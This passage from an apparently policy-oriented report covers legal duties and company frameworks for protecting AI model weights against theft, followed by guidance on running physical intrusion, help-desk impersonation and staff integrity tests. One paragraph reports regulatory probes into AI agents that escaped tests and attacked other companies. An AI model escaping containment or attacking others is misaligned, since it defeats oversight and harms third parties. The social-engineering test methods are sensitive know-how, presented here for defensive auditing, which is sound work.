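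The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission wanted to know how laboratories protect their physical infrastructure and prevent people or AI from stealing a model. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

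Virkkunen later said the security questions went to about ten companies, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. That number fits the drafters' estimate of how many providers the duties would cover. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Enforcement news since then has mainly concerned AI agents that escaped from tests and attacked other companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over these attacks. The article adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month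 or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So the Commission has not yet shown what protection it considers adequate against a bribed technician or a deceived help desk.

It has limited capacity to check the answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had wanted about 100 people in the AI safety unit.

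### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main security duty covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised change or transfer "by internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This wording includes insiders, but the list of topics the framework must cover does not mention buildings, vetting or social engineering.

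The law requires a developer to follow its own framework and forbids materially false statements about whether it does, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company promises in its framework to test its doors every year, skipping a year breaks the law. If it promises only "appropriate physical safeguards", a violation is much harder to prove, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The company may redact details that would help an attacker, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

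If a technician steals a copy of a model and nobody has yet used it to cause harm, the provider might have to report the theft in the EU but not in California. California's SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, although other harm from a catastrophic risk can also count. A developer must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The EU Code lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

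New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 mentioned physical protections for frontier models. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought it close to California's law, which also requires a published framework and has a similar revenue threshold. The main differences are that New York has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and higher penalties for repeat violations. Both states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, but New York can seek up to $3 million for later ones, while California's limit stays at $1 million per violation.

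### Defence contracts, the UK code and ISO/IEC 27001

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 deals with physical security more directly, but only for suppliers with relevant defence contracts. Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it uses. The framework must cover insider threats and supply-chain tampering, and the department must add it to its contract rules. A supplier's specific duties will depend on the framework and its contract, because Congress did not itself prescribe measures such as fences or escorts.

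The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its 13 principles include training staff, protecting assets and infrastructure, securing the supply chain and disposing of data and models safely. A company faces no penalty for ignoring the code, although in doing so it may break laws, such as those on personal data.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, of which eight concern people and 14 concern physical security. These 22 include screening staff, controlling entry to buildings and disposing of equipment securely. An organisation chooses which part of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and explains any controls it leaves out. An outside auditor then checks the system, usually with a visit each year and a full renewal every three years.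 The standard is binding only when a contract or a law requires it, and RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are also guidance rather than law.

For a small provider, ISO/IEC 27001 may matter more in practice than the AI Act, because business customers often ask for a certificate before signing a contract. The provider should check whether the certified scope includes its help desk, even if another company runs it.

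### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

All three companies have signed the EU Code, and each has its own framework. These frameworks change often, so the date of each version matters.

| | Attackers | Physical and personnel measures | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security standard in use since May 2025 | Covers criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders; excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable states | Approved devices and protection against insiders; goals for data-centre security added in October 2026 | Publishes risk reports but withholds some caveats |
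| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Does not grade attackers as RAND does | Relies mainly on access management, monitoring and secure development | Lists regular independent security audits |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 | Follows RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4 depending on what the model can do | Refers to RAND's levels instead of listing its own rules for doors or vetting | RAND's levels give outsiders a yardstick, but not proof that Google meets it |

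Anthropic's promise is the easiest to compare with a particular attack. It probably covers an employee who copies files for money, but it does not cover an agent trained by a foreign intelligence service. Readers can't work out OpenAI's position this way, because its list of controls doesn't show how capable an attacker those controls should stop.

Google DeepMind recommends protection in line with SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, and in line with SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. To follow the EU Code, Google must add protection against insiders to the SL2 measures.

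None of these frameworks would let an outsider judge whether a stranger could walk into a particular building. A company has good reason not to publish the weak points of its entrances. But it could publish how many intrusion tests it ran in a year, how often the testers got in and how long it took to fix the faults, without helping an attacker much.

### How to run a physical intrusion test

In a physical intrusion test, a provider hires people to try to get into its building. This is risky for the testers, because a guard who does not know about the test may treat them as criminals.

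1. Authorisation. A senior executive signs a letter that names the testers, the buildings and the dates. Whoever controls the building must agree as well. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers whom the state's court administration had hired to break into a county courthouse. The county's sheriff had not known about the test and disputed the state's right to order it. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. A provider that rents space in a data centre has the same problem unless its contract gives it the right to test.
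2. Scope. The testers get a goal that a real attacker might have, such as leaving a dummy recorder in the executive meeting room. In one round they start as strangers. In another they carry an ordinary employee's badge, since an insider would already have one.
3. Safety limits. They don't force doors, set off fire alarms, touch running servers or run from a guard. Each carries the letter and two phone numbers that someone will answer at any hour. One person in the security control room knows about the test and can stop it. The dummy has no microphone, and a label inside gives the security team's number.
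4. Measures of success. The testers record how far they got, which barriers stopped them, who challenged them and how long that took. The provider also notes how many days pass before anyone finds the dummy. "They got in" is less useful than "they passed reception in four minutes and no one challenged them for an hour."
5. Follow-up. The testers remove and count everything they left behind. Each fault gets an owner and a deadline, and the testers try the same route again after the repair. The report goes to few people, because it amounts to a set of instructions for breaking in.

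If testers follow an employee through a door, their report should identify the door rather than the employee, because the provider can fix the door.

### How to test a help desk

A help-desk test needs permission from the provider and from any contractor that employs the help-desk agents. It also needs the consent of the employees who will be impersonated. Otherwise, a successful test could lock an engineer out of her account before a deadline, and the caller would be using her personal details without permission.

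The testers agree on what the caller may know, such as anything on a public website plus an employee number that a criminal could have bought. Some callers should make harmless enquiries first, as Scattered Spider does, to see whether help desk agents notice several people asking about the same engineer. If an agent agrees to a reset, the caller ends the test, and a supervisor monitoring the call cancels the request before the new credentials work.

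California and some other states require everyone on a confidential call to consent to a recording. Testers there can take notes, or use the help desk's normal recording if callers hear a notice that the call is being recorded.

A test of the help desk should mix impostors with employees who have lost their keys, and measure both how often impostors get a reset and how long real employees wait. It should also record whether agents made the call-back and whether the warning reached the employee's other devices. If the test counted only successful impostors, a desk that refused every request would score perfectly while leaving real employees unable to work. A manager who saw only that count might also respond with rules so slow that staff find ways around them.

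Someone should tell each agent about the test the same day. If the reset tool lets several agents skip the same step, it needs fixing. An agent who ends a suspicious call deserves thanks, even if the caller really was the finance director.

### How to run an integrity test

The EU Code calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" but doesn't explain the term. It could reasonably mean giving employees a staged chance to break a security rule and checking whether they refuse and report it. In such a test, a colleague might ask a custodian of model weights to approve a transfer without a ticket, or a stranger might offer a researcher a fee for an hour's advice and then ask about an unreleased model.

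This kind of test is more intrusive than the others because it tests a person's honesty and not only whether they follow a procedure. Lawyers, the personnel department and someone senior outside the employee's line of management should approve it, and in some countries the employer must consult staff representatives. The provider should select people by their access, or at random among those with the same access, so that a manager cannot order a test on someone they dislike.

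The offer should also be ordinary. Offering half a million dollars to an employee with a sick child shows only that desperate people can be tempted, and may create wrongdoing that would never have happened otherwise. Testers should not use romance, threats, debts, illness or family members. Any file they let an employee take should be a decoy, so that the test can't cause a leak.

The most informative measure is how soon the employee reports the approach. A refusal on its own is weak evidence of honesty, since a real spy may recognise the test or already have a better buyer. If an employee bends a rule to help a colleague, the provider should talk to them and perhaps offer more training. If an employee tries to sell what they believe are real secrets, the provider has to restrict their access and investigate, but it should let them respond to the evidence before deciding anything else.

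A provider can often learn as much by testing a control as by trying to corrupt an employee. For example, a custodian who knows about the test can submit an improper request to copy a harmless file. If the second approver accepts it without checking, the provider has learned that its two-person rule is weak.

### What a certificate or a passed test does not prove

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that an auditor found that a management system met the standard within a stated scope. That scope may include the company's cloud service but not its research office. The auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records, but usually does not test the help desk by calling it and posing as an engineer. A certificate can be up to three years old, although the yearly visits should catch some changes.

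A test comes closer to a real attack, but a few attempts can't show much about safeguards that fail only rarely. Suppose ten testers try to enter a building and all ten fail. If strangers could really get in 26 per cent of the time, all ten testers would still fail in about one such test in 20, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The result therefore can't rule out a success rate as high as 26 per cent.

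| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still consistent with the result (95 per cent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even the second row is not very reassuring, because an attacker with a 5.8 per cent chance on each call would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent calls. Few providers will run 300 test break-ins, but they can make a few hundred test calls to a help desk over several years. The figures hold only if the testers are as good as the attackers and nothing changes between the test and the attack.

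Testers have a few weeks and must follow safety rules, while a foreign intelligence service may have years and can bribe people or threaten their families. Passing a test is therefore poor evidence that a provider can resist a state. Failing one is more informative, because a single successful attack proves that a route exists.

There is also no agreed specification for testing an AI company against the most capable attackers. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked writing such a specification second for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities, and ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells both testing and auditing, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The conflict of interest doesn't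 make the ranking wrong, but a buyer should ask any testing firm to define success before testing starts, and should buy any repairs from a different firm.

### When it is fair to deceive staff

The case for deceiving agents in a test is that real attackers give no warning. If agents know that a test call will come on Tuesday, they will be careful that day, and the test will show how well they can follow the procedure rather than how well they usually do.

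The case against testing employees with simulated attacks is that they have not agreed to be tricked by their employer, and a humiliating test can do lasting harm. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent staff a test email that promised a $650 holiday bonus, and apologised after complaints. A criminal might well have used the same lure, but employees who feel mocked by their own security team may be slower to contact it about a real problem.

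General consent resolves much of this conflict. When people join, a provider can tell them that it runs unannounced tests, what those tests will never involve, and how it uses the results, keeping only the dates and cover stories secret. Pay, redundancies, illness and immigration status make effective lures, but they should be off limits. A more ordinary story can show whether staff check an unusual request.

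The burden of testing should also be shared fairly. Companies can easily test call-centre workers and receptionists repeatedly while leaving executives alone, even though executives know more secrets and can order people to ignore the rules. A chief executive who agrees to be tested, and tells staff when she fails, makes it easier for everyone else to report a mistake.
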